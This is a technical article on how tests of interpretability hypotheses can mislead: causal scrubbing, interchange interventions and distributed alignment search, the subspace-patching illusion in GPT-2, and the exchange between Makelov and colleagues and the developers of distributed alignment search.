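The output is right in every row, so the hypothesis recovers 100% of the performance, and comparing the outputs input by input reveals no errors. But the last two rows never occur in the intact network, and K and L do nothing in the other rows. The test correctly shows that the network can do without R's information about the input, but not that R does nothing in a normal run.

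A more detailed version of the same hypothesis fails. If K and L form a separate node from the final sum, the algorithm draws $r_1$ and $r_2$ from independent inputs, and the output becomes $x + r_2 - r_1$. Its average squared error is 0.5, the same as with shuffled answers, so the recovered performance drops from 100% to 0%.

### False or vague hypotheses that pass

Causal scrubbing can't distinguish two accounts of what happens inside a single node if both give the same outputs. Suppose a hypothesis has one node that sorts a list. It can pass whether the model uses quicksort, which first separates small numbers from large ones, or mergesort, which sorts parts of the list separately and then combines them. The hypothesis is true in both cases, so passing is no evidence that the model uses quicksort.

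Causal scrubbing can distinguish quicksort from mergesort if the hypothesis has a node for each step of quicksort. It then swaps intermediate results that quicksort would treat as equivalent, which would generally make a model that runs mergesort give wrong answers.

We can therefore think of scrubbing as testing a demanding prediction of the hypothesis, that making all the permitted swaps together leaves average performance unchanged. Passing is stronger evidence when the hypothesis permits many swaps. Under a hypothesis that every detail of every activation matters, the algorithm can't swap anything, so the hypothesis automatically recovers 100% of performance.

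The hypothesis can also specify the wrong feature. If two features always occur together in the dataset, causal scrubbing allows the same swaps for both. In the parentheses model, two attention heads seem to check that the numbers of opening and closing parentheses match and that the sequence starts with an opening one. A hypothesis with only the first check still recovered 88% of the performance, compared with 93% for a hypothesis with both checks.

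Averaging creates another problem, because errors on different inputs can cancel. Suppose a model should add four numbers, the last of which is always +1 or −1, but its answer is always 2 too high. Someone wrongly hypothesizes that the model ignores the last number. Causal scrubbing can then replace that number at random. Half the time its sign stays the same and the error is still 2. Replacing +1 with −1 reduces the error to 0, while replacing −1 with +1 increases it to 4. The average error is still 2, as in the intact model, so the false hypothesis passes.

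Comparing the outputs on each input would catch this. But researchers sometimes want to explain only average performance. If part of the model's output is random interference, matching every output would require them to explain the interference too.

Scrubbing can also improve performance by removing a harmful correlation. If a model's output contains two error terms, $u$ and $v$, their combined variance is

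$$\text{Var}(u+v) = \text{Var}(u) + \text{Var}(v) + 2\,\text{Cov}(u,v)$$

Drawing $u$ and $v$ from different inputs removes the last term. If the errors usually point the same way, the scrubbed model is less noisy than the real one, which can hide a loss elsewhere. Leaving out parts that make the right answer less likely, such as the negative name movers, can have a similar effect.

With a false hypothesis, causal scrubbing can even introduce right answers that the model can't work out. For example, a model might guess at random on low-stakes yes-or-no questions and answer "don't know" on high-stakes ones. The false hypothesis might be that it works out the right answer to the high-stakes questions. If the right answer to one of them is "yes", causal scrubbing can replace the model's output with its output on a low-stakes question where it happened to guess "yes". The scrubbed model then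 sometimes answers high-stakes questions correctly, although the real model never does.

Redwood Research acknowledges that a false hypothesis can pass causal scrubbing. Its researchers suggest letting an adversary add to the hypothesis whichever details change the result most. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) uses a related idea, training against both random and adversarially chosen ablations.

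### Tests that should break the behavior

Causal scrubbing only makes swaps that shouldn't change the model's behavior if the hypothesis is right. A commenter on Redwood Research's post asked whether researchers could also make swaps that should change the behavior, and check that it does. The reply was that this might be a good idea, but such a test could push the model off-distribution and fail even if the hypothesis correctly describes how the model normally works.

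For example, in the original toy network, without L, R supplies the whole output, but removing R's signal for $x = 1$ raises the output instead of lowering it, because K fires. A test that removes this signal would therefore seem to refute a correct hypothesis.

### What the percentages mean

Redwood Research's own explanations did only moderately well. For the parentheses model, recovered performance fell to 72% once the hypothesis specified in more detail how the heads did their checks. Even that figure overstates the explanation's success. The scrubbed model's loss, a measure of prediction error, was 1.22, which is worse than the loss of about 0.57 from always predicting a 26% chance that a sequence is balanced, the overall share of balanced sequences.

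The researchers also tested a simple account of the induction heads in a two-layer model, and it recovered only 35%. They raised this to 86% by adding more paths for information and letting the heads match three consecutive tokens instead of one. The method exposed gaps in a familiar explanation and helped the researchers fill them.

One author later wrote in the comments that they had been wrong to think they knew how to interpret these percentages. An explanation that recovers half the performance might be mostly right with minor factors missing, or too incomplete to be useful. In a later review, an author still considered the measure the most reasonable available, but said the poor results had helped persuade the team to give up interpretability research. The reviewer also suggested that few others adopted the method partly because it is tedious to implement and makes explanations look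 bad.

Barez and colleagues still list causal scrubbing as one of two popular ways to validate a circuit, but simpler ablations remain common. For example, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation for its main experiments and repeats them with mean ablation.

### Circuits in weight-sparse transformers

Even circuits from models designed to be easy to interpret fall short of full causal scrubbing. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models at OpenAI on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers then learned a mask to search for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models with the same overall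 prediction loss. The circuit that decides whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges. The nodes are small units, such as single neurons, and are much smaller than attention heads.

The researchers tested the circuits with mean ablation, which fixes every other node at its average over the training data. They acknowledge that causal scrubbing requires more in two ways. First, any two values of a node with the same supposed meaning should be interchangeable. They tested this by restricting each node to two values, which worked for some tasks but not others. Some nodes carry more than a yes or no. For example, one distinguishes between being outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list. Second, it should be possible to replace an unimportant node's value with any other value it takes on the training data. In early experiments, this requirement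 was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation.

Gao and colleagues nevertheless argue that using mean ablation loses little. Going off-distribution matters only if the circuit depends on the supposedly irrelevant nodes, and even then it should hurt performance much more often than it helps. They expect unpredictable effects to mostly add noise, and think these effects are unlikely to make the models look more interpretable than they are. To guard against missing variation, they also removed the circuits from the otherwise intact models, and performance collapsed.

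The argument about off-distribution effects is weaker for circuits found by a search. Most unnatural combinations may well hurt performance, but the search selects for the exceptions that help.

Gao and colleagues also prefer mean ablation to swapping activations between paired prompts, because swaps miss the parts of a circuit that carry information both prompts share. In one task, the model must track whether a variable holds a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so the swap misses the part of the circuit that copies the name. This is a good reason to avoid closely matched pairs, but it isn't an objection to causal scrubbing, which can draw replacements from the whole dataset.

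A replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, found that the search can build circuits for tasks the model doesn't perform. In the normal version of one task, the model continues a sentence about a named person with "he" or "she". In the replication, the search instead targeted a circuit that outputs "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with over 95% accuracy, while the normal task took about 10 nodes. In a circuit for the normal task, an attention head attended evenly to all tokens, but in the full model it focused on the name.

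These experiments mostly used zero ablation because it gave smaller circuits, though the replication acknowledges that mean ablation may have given more faithful ones. The replication also describes causal scrubbing as on the right track but possibly too strict.

Gao and colleagues' best evidence about the full model's route comes from testing a prediction. One of their circuits decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. If the full model does this too, a long enough list should dilute the signal and make the model mistake a nested list for a flat one. The full model made this mistake, and its errors tracked the strength of the signal. Since the researchers changed only the prompt, replacement signals can't explain the result.

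## Does a successful interchange intervention reveal the model's own mechanism?

A successful interchange intervention does not by itself reveal the model's own mechanism. The test is harder to pass by accident than causal scrubbing because it includes swaps that should change the model's answer. But researchers often train the swap until it changes the answer as their hypothesis predicts, and a trained swap can have effects that the full model's own signals don't.

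### Swaps that should change the answer

An interchange intervention runs the model on one input, the base, while replacing some of its activations with those from another input, the source. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) use these swaps in *Causal Abstraction* to test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. They match each intermediate step of the algorithm to a part of the network, then make the corresponding swap in both. If the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning a correct simplification of it, the two give the same answer after every swap.

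In their example, the input is two pairs of shapes, and the right answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results:

| | First pair | Second pair | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | pentagon, pentagon: same | triangle, square: different | false |
| Source | square, pentagon: different | triangle, triangle: same | false |
| Base with the source's first check | different | different | true |

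The algorithm predicts "true" after the swap, although neither input gives that answer on its own. A network that also switches to "true" has passed a fairly demanding test.

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand that scores 100%. With three shapes there are 81 inputs, so comparing outputs allows only 81 tests. Swaps allow more, because there are 6,561 ways to pair a base with a source, and 531,441 ways if each of the algorithm's two checks has its own source.

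The best argument for interchange interventions is that they test what the network would do if one of its internal steps had come out differently. LIME, by contrast, fits a simple model to a network's outputs, so it gives any two networks with the same outputs the same explanation.

### Training the part to swap

Networks often spread a variable over many neurons that also do other things, so swapping whole neurons may swap too much. Subspace patching swaps only the part of an activation vector that lies along chosen directions. If $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the vectors at the same place in the base and source runs, the patched vector is

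$$h_b + PP^\top(h_s - h_b)$$

The columns of $P$ are perpendicular directions of length 1. Multiplying by $PP^\top$ keeps the part of the difference that lies along them and drops the rest. With one column, the swap changes the base vector only along that direction, so that it matches the source along it. With as many columns as the vector has entries, the swap copies the whole source vector.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds $P$ by gradient descent and keeps the network's weights fixed. For each base and source, the algorithm determines the answer the network should give after the swap. Training minimizes a cross-entropy loss, which falls as the network assigns that answer more probability. Researchers then usually measure IIA on held-out pairs.

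When researchers trained a network on the shapes task instead of building it by hand, they could not tell from its weights how it worked, but DAS found directions that matched the two checks. However, DAS, like a search for a mask, selects swaps that work, whether or not the network makes similar changes on its own.

### A part that does more than the whole

Copying the whole vector involves no training, so its effect must come from the network. Copying only a trained part of the vector often has a larger effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, found this in published results from CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 grammar tasks. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains the part to be copied, had a median score 2.1 to 3.1 times that of copying the whole vector, depending on model size. In another published result, one trained direction for sentiment in Pythia-1.4b scored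 109.8%, while copying everything at that layer scores exactly 100%.

The sentiment result is weak evidence. When Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the experiment, they got 114.7%, with a 95% interval from 85.0% to 137.4%, so the true figure may not exceed 100%. The CausalGym result is more solid, although the benchmark's code had mixed up the positions of the base and source tokens, which affected 19 tasks. On the other ten, DAS beat whole-vector copying in all 90 combinations of task and model size, while the other methods did so in 76 of 600. After they fixed the code and retrained DAS at five of the sizes, it also stayed ahead on the 19 affected tasks.

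As with circuits that leave out opposing heads, a part can do more than the whole if the rest pushes the other way. If swapping one part raises the logit difference by 3 and swapping the rest lowers it by 2, copying the whole vector raises it by only 1. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that the effects of perpendicular parts add up like this to first order, meaning as long as the output responds to the changes roughly linearly. If $\Delta = h_s - h_b$ and the vector $w$ gives the output's sensitivity to each entry, then

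$$w^\top\Delta = w^\top PP^\top\Delta + w^\top(I - PP^\top)\Delta$$

The left side is the effect of the whole, and the terms on the right are the effects of the part and the remainder. The part therefore has a larger effect than the whole exactly when the remainder's effect is negative.

It is tempting to conclude that DAS has isolated the concept and left behind some other feature that opposes it. But no such feature is necessary. In one of their examples, the vector has only two entries. The source differs from the base only in the first, so $\Delta = (1, 0)$, and the output is equally sensitive to both, so $w = (1, 1)$. The direction with the largest effect lies halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$:

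| What the swap copies | Change in first entry | Change in second entry | Effect on output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Part along the best direction | 0.854 | 0.354 | 1.21 |
| Remainder | 0.146 | −0.354 | −0.21 |

The second entry is the same for both inputs, but the partial swap changes it. The remainder has a negative effect only because it undoes that change.

How large the excess can get depends on the angle $\theta$ between $\Delta$ and $w$:

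$$\frac{\text{largest effect of one direction}}{\text{effect of the whole}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right)$$

At the example's 45° angle, this gives 1.21. In real models, on tasks with two possible answers, the median angle just before the output was 79.7°, which gives about 3.3. Predictions from the angle were typically within 6% of the largest effect a direct search found.

Tanyel and Ayvaz also tested whether the noun itself was the opposing feature. Some CausalGym pairs change the noun along with its number, such as "senators" and "minister", so the change of noun might have counteracted the change in number. With pairs that changed only the number, the median effect of DAS was still 1.20 to 2.14 times that of the whole vector, depending on the model. This rules out the noun, but some other feature of plural words could still be the opposing feature.

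### The training objective sets the size of the effect

Cross-entropy reaches zero only when the network assigns all its probability to the desired answer. The network rarely does this even when it runs on the source input, so training still favors swaps that push the answer's probability above its value on that input.

Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training objective of distributed alignment search (DAS). At the last vector before the output, copying the whole vector from a run on another input has the same effect as replacing the whole input. When they trained DAS there with cross-entropy, which maximizes the answer's probability, its median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times as large as that of full replacement across 14 models. When they trained it from the same starting directions to match the full-replacement effect instead, it differed from that effect by a median of 3.0%.

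The exceptions also fit this explanation. On some tasks the wrong answer, "ever", already had a probability below 1%, so lowering it further barely reduced the loss, and training with cross-entropy stopped well short of the largest possible effect. A direction can also exceed the whole vector's effect without being trained. In the network, averaging the differences between two classes of input gave a direction with 0.88 times the whole vector's effect, and the average sensitivity gave one with 0.93 times. The direction halfway between them had 2.11 times the effect, as the two-entry example would suggest.

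A single place inside the network usually carries only some of the input's effect. When DAS was trained to match the full effect at such a place, it overshot by about as much as with cross-entropy. Most of the excess disappeared only when it was trained to match the effect of copying the whole vector at that place. If the same method on the same network can produce different effects depending on the training target, a larger effect isn't better evidence about the network.

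Even a swap that has an effect of the right size may be along the wrong direction. In the two-entry example, swapping along $\Delta$ has an effect of exactly 1, but so does swapping along $w$, which moves the second entry by 0.5.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) has the same problem, but some of the excess doesn't show up because IIA counts only whether each answer is right. Distributed alignment search (DAS) had a significantly larger effect than swapping the whole vector at 16,489 of 18,221 places inside six small models, and significantly higher accuracy at 8,800 of them.

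CausalGym controls for what training alone can achieve by subtracting each method's score on a version of the task with arbitrary labels. After this subtraction, DAS beat whole-vector copying on the median task at only the two smallest of nine model sizes.

### Effects at places the network barely uses

A map of where DAS succeeds could mislead researchers about the model's route. At 4,300 of the places Tanyel and Ayvaz examined, DAS changed the output although copying the whole vector had no significant positive effect. They had also tried copying the vector at each place together with one other part of the sentence, in case it worked only in combination. Most of the DAS effects at these 4,300 places were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of replacing the whole input and nine in ten below 43%.

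Most of this effect depends on changes in attention. A swap trained with distributed alignment search (DAS) can make later heads attend to a token that they otherwise mostly ignore. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held attention at its normal values, the total effect of DAS at these locations fell by 75%. Across all locations, holding attention fixed removed only about 10% of the effect of copying whole vectors.

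The distortion can be large. In a test on a movie review in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, copying the whole vector at the verb in layer 10 had about 10% of the effect of replacing the entire review. DAS reached 86% at the same location, but only 9% with attention held fixed. Researchers disagree about whether to call such effects illusions or signs of pathways that the network could use.

The comparison can also miss effects, because Tanyel and Ayvaz copied only the last token of each phrase and at most two phrases together. It also doesn't overturn every earlier result. CausalGym had traced how a model links a word like "no" to a later "ever", and copying whole vectors in Pythia-1b confirmed the path. The only difference was that DAS also showed an apparent effect at "no" in later layers, where copying the whole vector did almost nothing.

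### A flexible enough map fits any algorithm

DAS assumes that a variable lies along straight directions. If the network encodes it in a more complicated way, a researcher could first transform the vector with some other reversible function, swap part of the result and transform it back. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without limits on this function, or map, any network matches any algorithm for its task. They make five assumptions:

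1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
3. In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough parts, in a suitable order, to assign to the algorithm's steps.
5. The network solves the task.

These assumptions are reasonable for most language models, so the result is hard to dismiss as a special case. Roughly, the second assumption means the map can recover the whole input from the activations, and the third means it can output activations that produce whatever answer the algorithm predicts.

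*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses a small circuit to show how a change of variables can do this. The circuit solves the shapes task with ones and zeros in place of shapes. One unit, $D_1$, records whether the first pair matches, but no other part of the circuit uses its value. Another unit, $D_2$, computes the final answer in a single step, and the output copies $D_2$.

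We can also describe the same circuit with two new variables. Let $B_1$ equal $D_1$, and let $B_2$ record whether $D_1$ and $D_2$ agree. This loses no information, and $B_2$ is true exactly when the second pair matches. Described this way, the circuit seems to check each pair and compare the results.

It even passes the swap from the shapes example. For the base input, $D_1$ is true and $D_2$ is false, so $B_2$ is false. The swap sets $B_1$ to the source's value, false, and holds $B_2$ fixed, so $D_1$ and $D_2$ must still disagree. Translating back therefore sets $D_2$ to true, and the output changes as the two-check algorithm predicts. But it was the translation that put the new answer into $D_2$, and changing $D_1$ directly would not have changed the output.

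Sutter, Minder and colleagues show a similar result for trained maps in language models. They tested an algorithm for the IOI task with one intermediate variable, the order of the names. With a flexible nonlinear map, IIA reached 100% even on Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the network solves the task.

The usual reply is to restrict which maps are allowed. Philosophers had a similar debate about whether any physical system, such as a rock, computes anything we like under a suitable mapping of its states. Geiger, Harding and Icard think such arguments raise the question of which mappings should count, and they suggest approaching it through generalization and prediction. Testing generalization exposes some uninformative matches. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested their maps on names absent from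 training, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was low.

Allowing only linear maps also makes the test largely informative again. On the largest Pythia model tested, linear maps came close to perfect IIA only after full training, and IIA rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task. But this restriction makes sense only if the network encodes the variable linearly, and there is growing evidence that networks encode some variables nonlinearly. A linear map also sometimes got higher IIA than the model's accuracy, so it may have learned some of the task itself.

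### Linear maps can fit a false algorithm

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives examples in which a linear map passes an interchange intervention test for the wrong reason. Some directions in a network's activations distinguish inputs and others change the output, and a map can connect one of each kind even when the two are unrelated. In Pythia-1b, the researchers trained a map that made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the model preferred a singular or plural verb, although English has no such rule and the model doesn't follow one.

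Nobody would propose that rule as an explanation, but the same thing can happen with a plausible rule. Llama-3.1-8B answers 99.1% of two-digit addition problems correctly, and it might do so by carrying a one, as people do. The researchers found two dimensions that seemed to hold the carry. Turning the carry off with a swap there should change the model's answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81, and swaps often had the predicted effect. But deleting both dimensions left accuracy at 98.8%, about the same as deleting two random ones.

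Other parts of the model could have made up for the deletion, so the researchers also moved the activations within the two dimensions and recorded the answers. Problems with and without a carry differed along one diagonal, while the answer changed by ten only along the other. All the natural activations lay in the region where the answer didn't change. When the researchers did the same for real subject-verb agreement, singular and plural sentences each lay in the region that produced the matching verb.

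The map in these experiments was slightly more flexible than the one standard DAS uses, and standard DAS worked much less well on both tasks. A tighter restriction therefore helps, but the researchers prove that, under stricter conditions, even the maps standard DAS uses can connect unrelated directions. A tighter restriction also wouldn't remove the excess that Tanyel and Ayvaz measured, because a single direction is enough to produce it.

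## How can patching a subspace switch on an unused pathway?

Patching a subspace can switch on an unused pathway if the patched direction combines two others, one that varies with the input but can't affect the output and one that could affect the output but never varies. The patch uses variation along the first direction to change the activation along the second, which can then affect the output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) described this mechanism in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* and found examples of it in GPT-2 models. They call it an interpretability illusion, a label that some of the researchers behind distributed alignment search (DAS) reject.

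### Combining two directions that do nothing

Patching along a single direction $v$ can change the output only if the two inputs differ along $v$ and later parts of the network respond to $v$. A direction that the network uses to carry information has both properties, but so can a direction that combines two components, each supplying one of them.

Makelov and colleagues call a direction disconnected if changing the activation along it never affects the output. They call it dormant if it could affect the output but has nearly the same value on all natural inputs. Patching along either kind alone does nothing. Now take one of each, perpendicular and of length 1, and mix them equally:

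$$v = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,(v_{\text{disconnected}} + v_{\text{dormant}})$$

If the two inputs differ by $\delta$ along the disconnected direction, patching along $v$ adds

$$\frac{\delta}{2}\,v_{\text{disconnected}} + \frac{\delta}{2}\,v_{\text{dormant}}$$

The network ignores the first term and responds to the second, so half of a difference that had no effect now lies along a direction that has one. In general, the transferred fraction is $\sin\alpha\cos\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the angle between $v$ and the disconnected direction. This fraction peaks at one half for an equal mix, when $\alpha$ is 45°.

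Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that copies its input $x$ to its output. Its input weights are $w_1 = (1, 0, 1)$ and its output weights are $w_2 = (0, 2, 1)$, so

$$h = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3 = x$$

The third unit carries the signal. The first also equals $x$, but the output ignores it, and the second would affect the output but is always 0. Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5:

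| What the patch copies | Hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First and second units | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, the inputs differ by 4 in the first unit and by 0 in the second, so the patch adds 2 to each. The output includes twice the second unit, so the output rises by 4, from 1 to 5. The patch has the same effect as copying the third unit, even though neither of the first two units normally carries any signal to the output.

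Copying both of those units in full has no effect, even though the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 lies entirely within them. Tanyel and Ayvaz treat the illusion as a limiting case of the excess they measured in trained directions. Here, the entire effect of patching the direction is excess, because copying both units in full does nothing.

### Why MLP layers contain both kinds

An MLP layer in GPT-2 small expands the 768 numbers it reads from the residual stream into 3,072 neurons. A matrix, $W_{\text{out}}$, then turns the neurons' activations back into 768 numbers, so it must map at least 2,304 dimensions of the activations to zero. These dimensions form the nullspace of $W_{\text{out}}$ and are disconnected from the layer's output.

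Suppose one attention head sends a signal through the residual stream to a later head, and an MLP layer irrelevant to the task lies between them. Its position is enough to give the layer both a disconnected direction and a dormant one. The layer still reads the stream, so its neurons vary with the signal, and some of that variation falls in the nullspace, which provides the disconnected direction. The dormant direction exists because $W_{\text{out}}$ can write to any direction in the stream, so some pattern of neuron activity would produce the signal that the later head reads, even if that pattern never occurs on the task.

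One way to test for this is to split the patched direction into its component in the nullspace of $W_{\text{out}}$ and the remainder, then patch along the remainder alone. If the effect survives, the nullspace component wasn't responsible for it. If the effect mostly disappears, the patch relied on variation that $W_{\text{out}}$ normally discards.

### Name order in GPT-2 small

Makelov and colleagues applied this test to the IOI task. In the published circuit, the S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 pass the later name movers information about whether the repeated name came first or second. The layer 8 MLP lies on the path between them, but Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from it.

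The researchers used DAS to train one direction in this layer's neurons and another in the residual stream after layer 8, both at the last token. They swapped activations between prompts that differ only in the order of the names, such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" and the same prompt beginning "Then, John and Mary". A successful swap should make the model prefer "John". They measured the fractional decrease in the logit difference:

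$$1 - \frac{\text{logit difference after the patch}}{\text{logit difference before it}}$$

A value of 0% means no change, and a value above 100% means that the patched model typically prefers the wrong name.

| What the patch copies | MLP layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Trained direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
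| Disconnected part alone | 0% | 13.9% |

Copying the whole MLP activation makes the model slightly more confident in the right name, but copying only one direction of it removes nearly half of the logit difference. Most of that effect disappears when the disconnected part of the direction is removed. In the residual stream, removing the disconnected part makes little difference.

The two columns aren't quite equivalent. At least one later head can read any given direction in the residual stream, so the researchers counted a direction as disconnected if the three name movers' queries can't read it. This is an approximation, which is why the "disconnected" part has some effect by itself. The residual-stream direction also has a larger effect than the whole activation. It passes the test, but the size of its effect may be partly due to training.

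Other evidence supports the two interpretations. Normally, the MLP layer's output varies little with name order along the direction that the name movers are most sensitive to. After the patch, it differs strongly between the two orders, and the difference is reversed. The trained MLP direction also has roughly the predicted composition, with components of length about 0.65 in the nullspace and 0.75 outside it. The residual-stream direction, by contrast, is close to the one that most shifts the name movers' attention (a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions). The S-inhibition heads are the only heads whose output along the residual-stream direction depends on name order.

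The strongest evidence comes from an experiment that used an MLP layer with random weights. The researchers kept the real layer running and trained a direction in the random layer's neurons. They patched along that direction and added the resulting change in the random layer's output to the real layer's output. This lowered the logit difference more than patching along the direction in the real layer did. A random layer can't have learned anything about names, so a successful patch in an MLP layer isn't evidence of what that layer learned.

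Using more directions doesn't solve the problem. Patching 100 trained directions in the real layer gave a decrease of 62%. The decrease was 17% when the researchers split each direction into its disconnected part and the remainder, then patched the whole space that these parts span. As in the toy network, copying both parts in full breaks the link between them.

Makelov and colleagues recommend patching the residual stream because it is a bottleneck, so no earlier component can send a signal around the patch at that token. This protects only partly, because later heads can still read other tokens. Tanyel and Ayvaz found places where DAS worked but copying the whole vector didn't, all of them in the residual stream, and they say these places have the signature of this illusion.

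### Editing a fact that the layer may not store

The same mechanism can change which fact a model recalls. Makelov and colleagues took 40 pairs of facts that the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL gets right. The prompts for a pair might be "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". For each pair, they trained a direction in an MLP layer so that patching it from the second prompt into the first would make the model complete the first with the second's answer, which is "Rome" in this example.

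These patches often worked, and they did so in many layers. Copying the layer's whole activation, or patching along the direction without its disconnected part, had almost no effect. The difference between the two landmarks' activations also lay mostly along the disconnected part, as the mechanism requires. The conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) reports that this difference had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the disconnected part and 0.4 with the remainder.

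This result bears on a puzzle about model editing. ROME, a method for rewriting single facts, changes the output matrix of one MLP layer:

$$W'_{\text{out}} = W_{\text{out}} + ab^\top$$

The added matrix has rank one, so it can only add multiples of the vector $a$ to the layer's output. ROME's developers had used patching to locate the layers where a model stores a fact. But in 2023, Hase and colleagues found that ROME also works in layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored.

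Makelov and colleagues prove that every one-direction patch has a matching rank-one edit. If the layer's neurons have activations $u_b$ on the base prompt and $u_s$ on the source prompt, the patch changes the layer's output by

$$\big((u_s - u_b)^\top v\big)\,W_{\text{out}}v$$

The edit changes it by $(b^\top u_b)\,a$. If we set $a$ equal to the first expression and choose any $b$ with $b^\top u_b = 1$, the two changes are identical. The edit is permanent and affects every token, while the patch affects only one. In practice, though, the two changed the model's predictions almost equally.

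They also did the reverse, approximating real ROME edits with a closely related intervention on one direction. The match was good in layers 20 to 35. When they removed the disconnected part, the intervention produced less than 0.1% of the possible increase in the new answer's probability. An edit can therefore succeed through a dormant pathway whether or not the layer stores the fact. Such an edit still serves its purpose, which is to change the model, but its success doesn't show that the fact was stored there.

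### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) accept that such directions will be common but deny that they are illusions. They begin with the toy network, where the nullspace test seems to reject the direction that everyone agrees is real.

The output weights (0, 2, 1) ignore the first unit, but they also ignore the direction (0, −1, 2), because 2 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = 0. The "true" direction, (0, 0, 1), therefore has a disconnected part too:

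$$(0, 0, 1) = (0, -0.4, 0.8) + (0, 0.4, 0.2)$$

The first vector on the right has no effect on the output. Patching along the second gives an output of 1.8, compared with 5 for the full direction. The "true" direction so loses 80% of its effect and counts as illusory by this test.

This calculation depends on a detail. Makelov and colleagues' code rescales the remaining part to length 1 before patching. Wu and colleagues mention this in a footnote and say it would make the loss larger, but in fact it removes the loss. The rescaled patch produces the hidden state (1, 1.6, 1.8), and 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5. Still, the rescaled test doesn't identify the illusory direction either:

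| Direction | Output of the full patch | Without the disconnected part | Same, rescaled to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "True": (0, 0, 1) | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| "Illusory": (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

The toy network's output depends on only one direction, so every direction has the same remainder after rescaling. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps more of its effect than the true one does. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test can't distinguish the true direction from the illusory one in this network. The test is more informative in GPT-2 small's MLP layer, where the remainder can lie anywhere in 768 dimensions.

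Their broader point also applies beyond the toy network. Activations on natural inputs fill only a small part of the available space, and that part need not be perpendicular to the directions that later layers ignore. A genuine representation will usually vary along some of those directions. Ordinary patches use this variation too, since (0, 0, 1) is a single neuron. A direction's reliance on a disconnected part therefore isn't enough to show that it is spurious. For the MLP layer in GPT-2 small, the −8% from copying the whole activation is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on how anyone splits the direction.

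### Did the search in the MLP layer fail?

Wu and colleagues also argue that patching the MLP layer rarely worked in the first place. The trained direction there changed the model's preferred name in only 4.2% of swaps, compared with 74.8% for the one in the residual stream. When they repeated the experiment, they got about 4% and 70%. Their own studies routinely find much higher interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), such as about 85% for a reasoning task in the language model Alpaca. On this view, the low accuracy of the direction DAS found in the MLP layer correctly indicated that the layer has almost nothing to do with name order, and anyone who checked the accuracy would have discarded the direction.

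They add that the fractional decrease can make a trivial change look large. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 50.5% to 50.25%, the logit difference halves, but the model's behavior barely changes.

That example doesn't fit the IOI result well. The average logit difference on these prompts was about 3.3, so a 46.7% decrease would leave about 1.8, lowering the odds in favor of the right name from roughly 27 to 1 to roughly 6 to 1. This is a substantial change, even though the right name usually still has the higher logit.

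Accuracy can also miss components that matter. Makelov and colleagues point out that four heads write the name-order signal and three heads do most of the reading, so changing one component will seldom flip the answer. When Wu and colleagues trained a direction in each head of layer 8 separately, every head had an accuracy of 0%, including the S-inhibition heads 8.6 and 8.10. Yet when they patched the layer's heads jointly, leaving out either of those two caused the largest drops in accuracy. They conclude that the information is spread across heads. Since a head can contribute despite an accuracy of 0%, an accuracy of 4.2% doesn't show that patching a direction in the MLP layer has no effect.

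The search found a direction that shifts the answer considerably but does not control it. A researcher who used the logit difference to look for contributing components could have taken this as a success and added the layer to the circuit by mistake.

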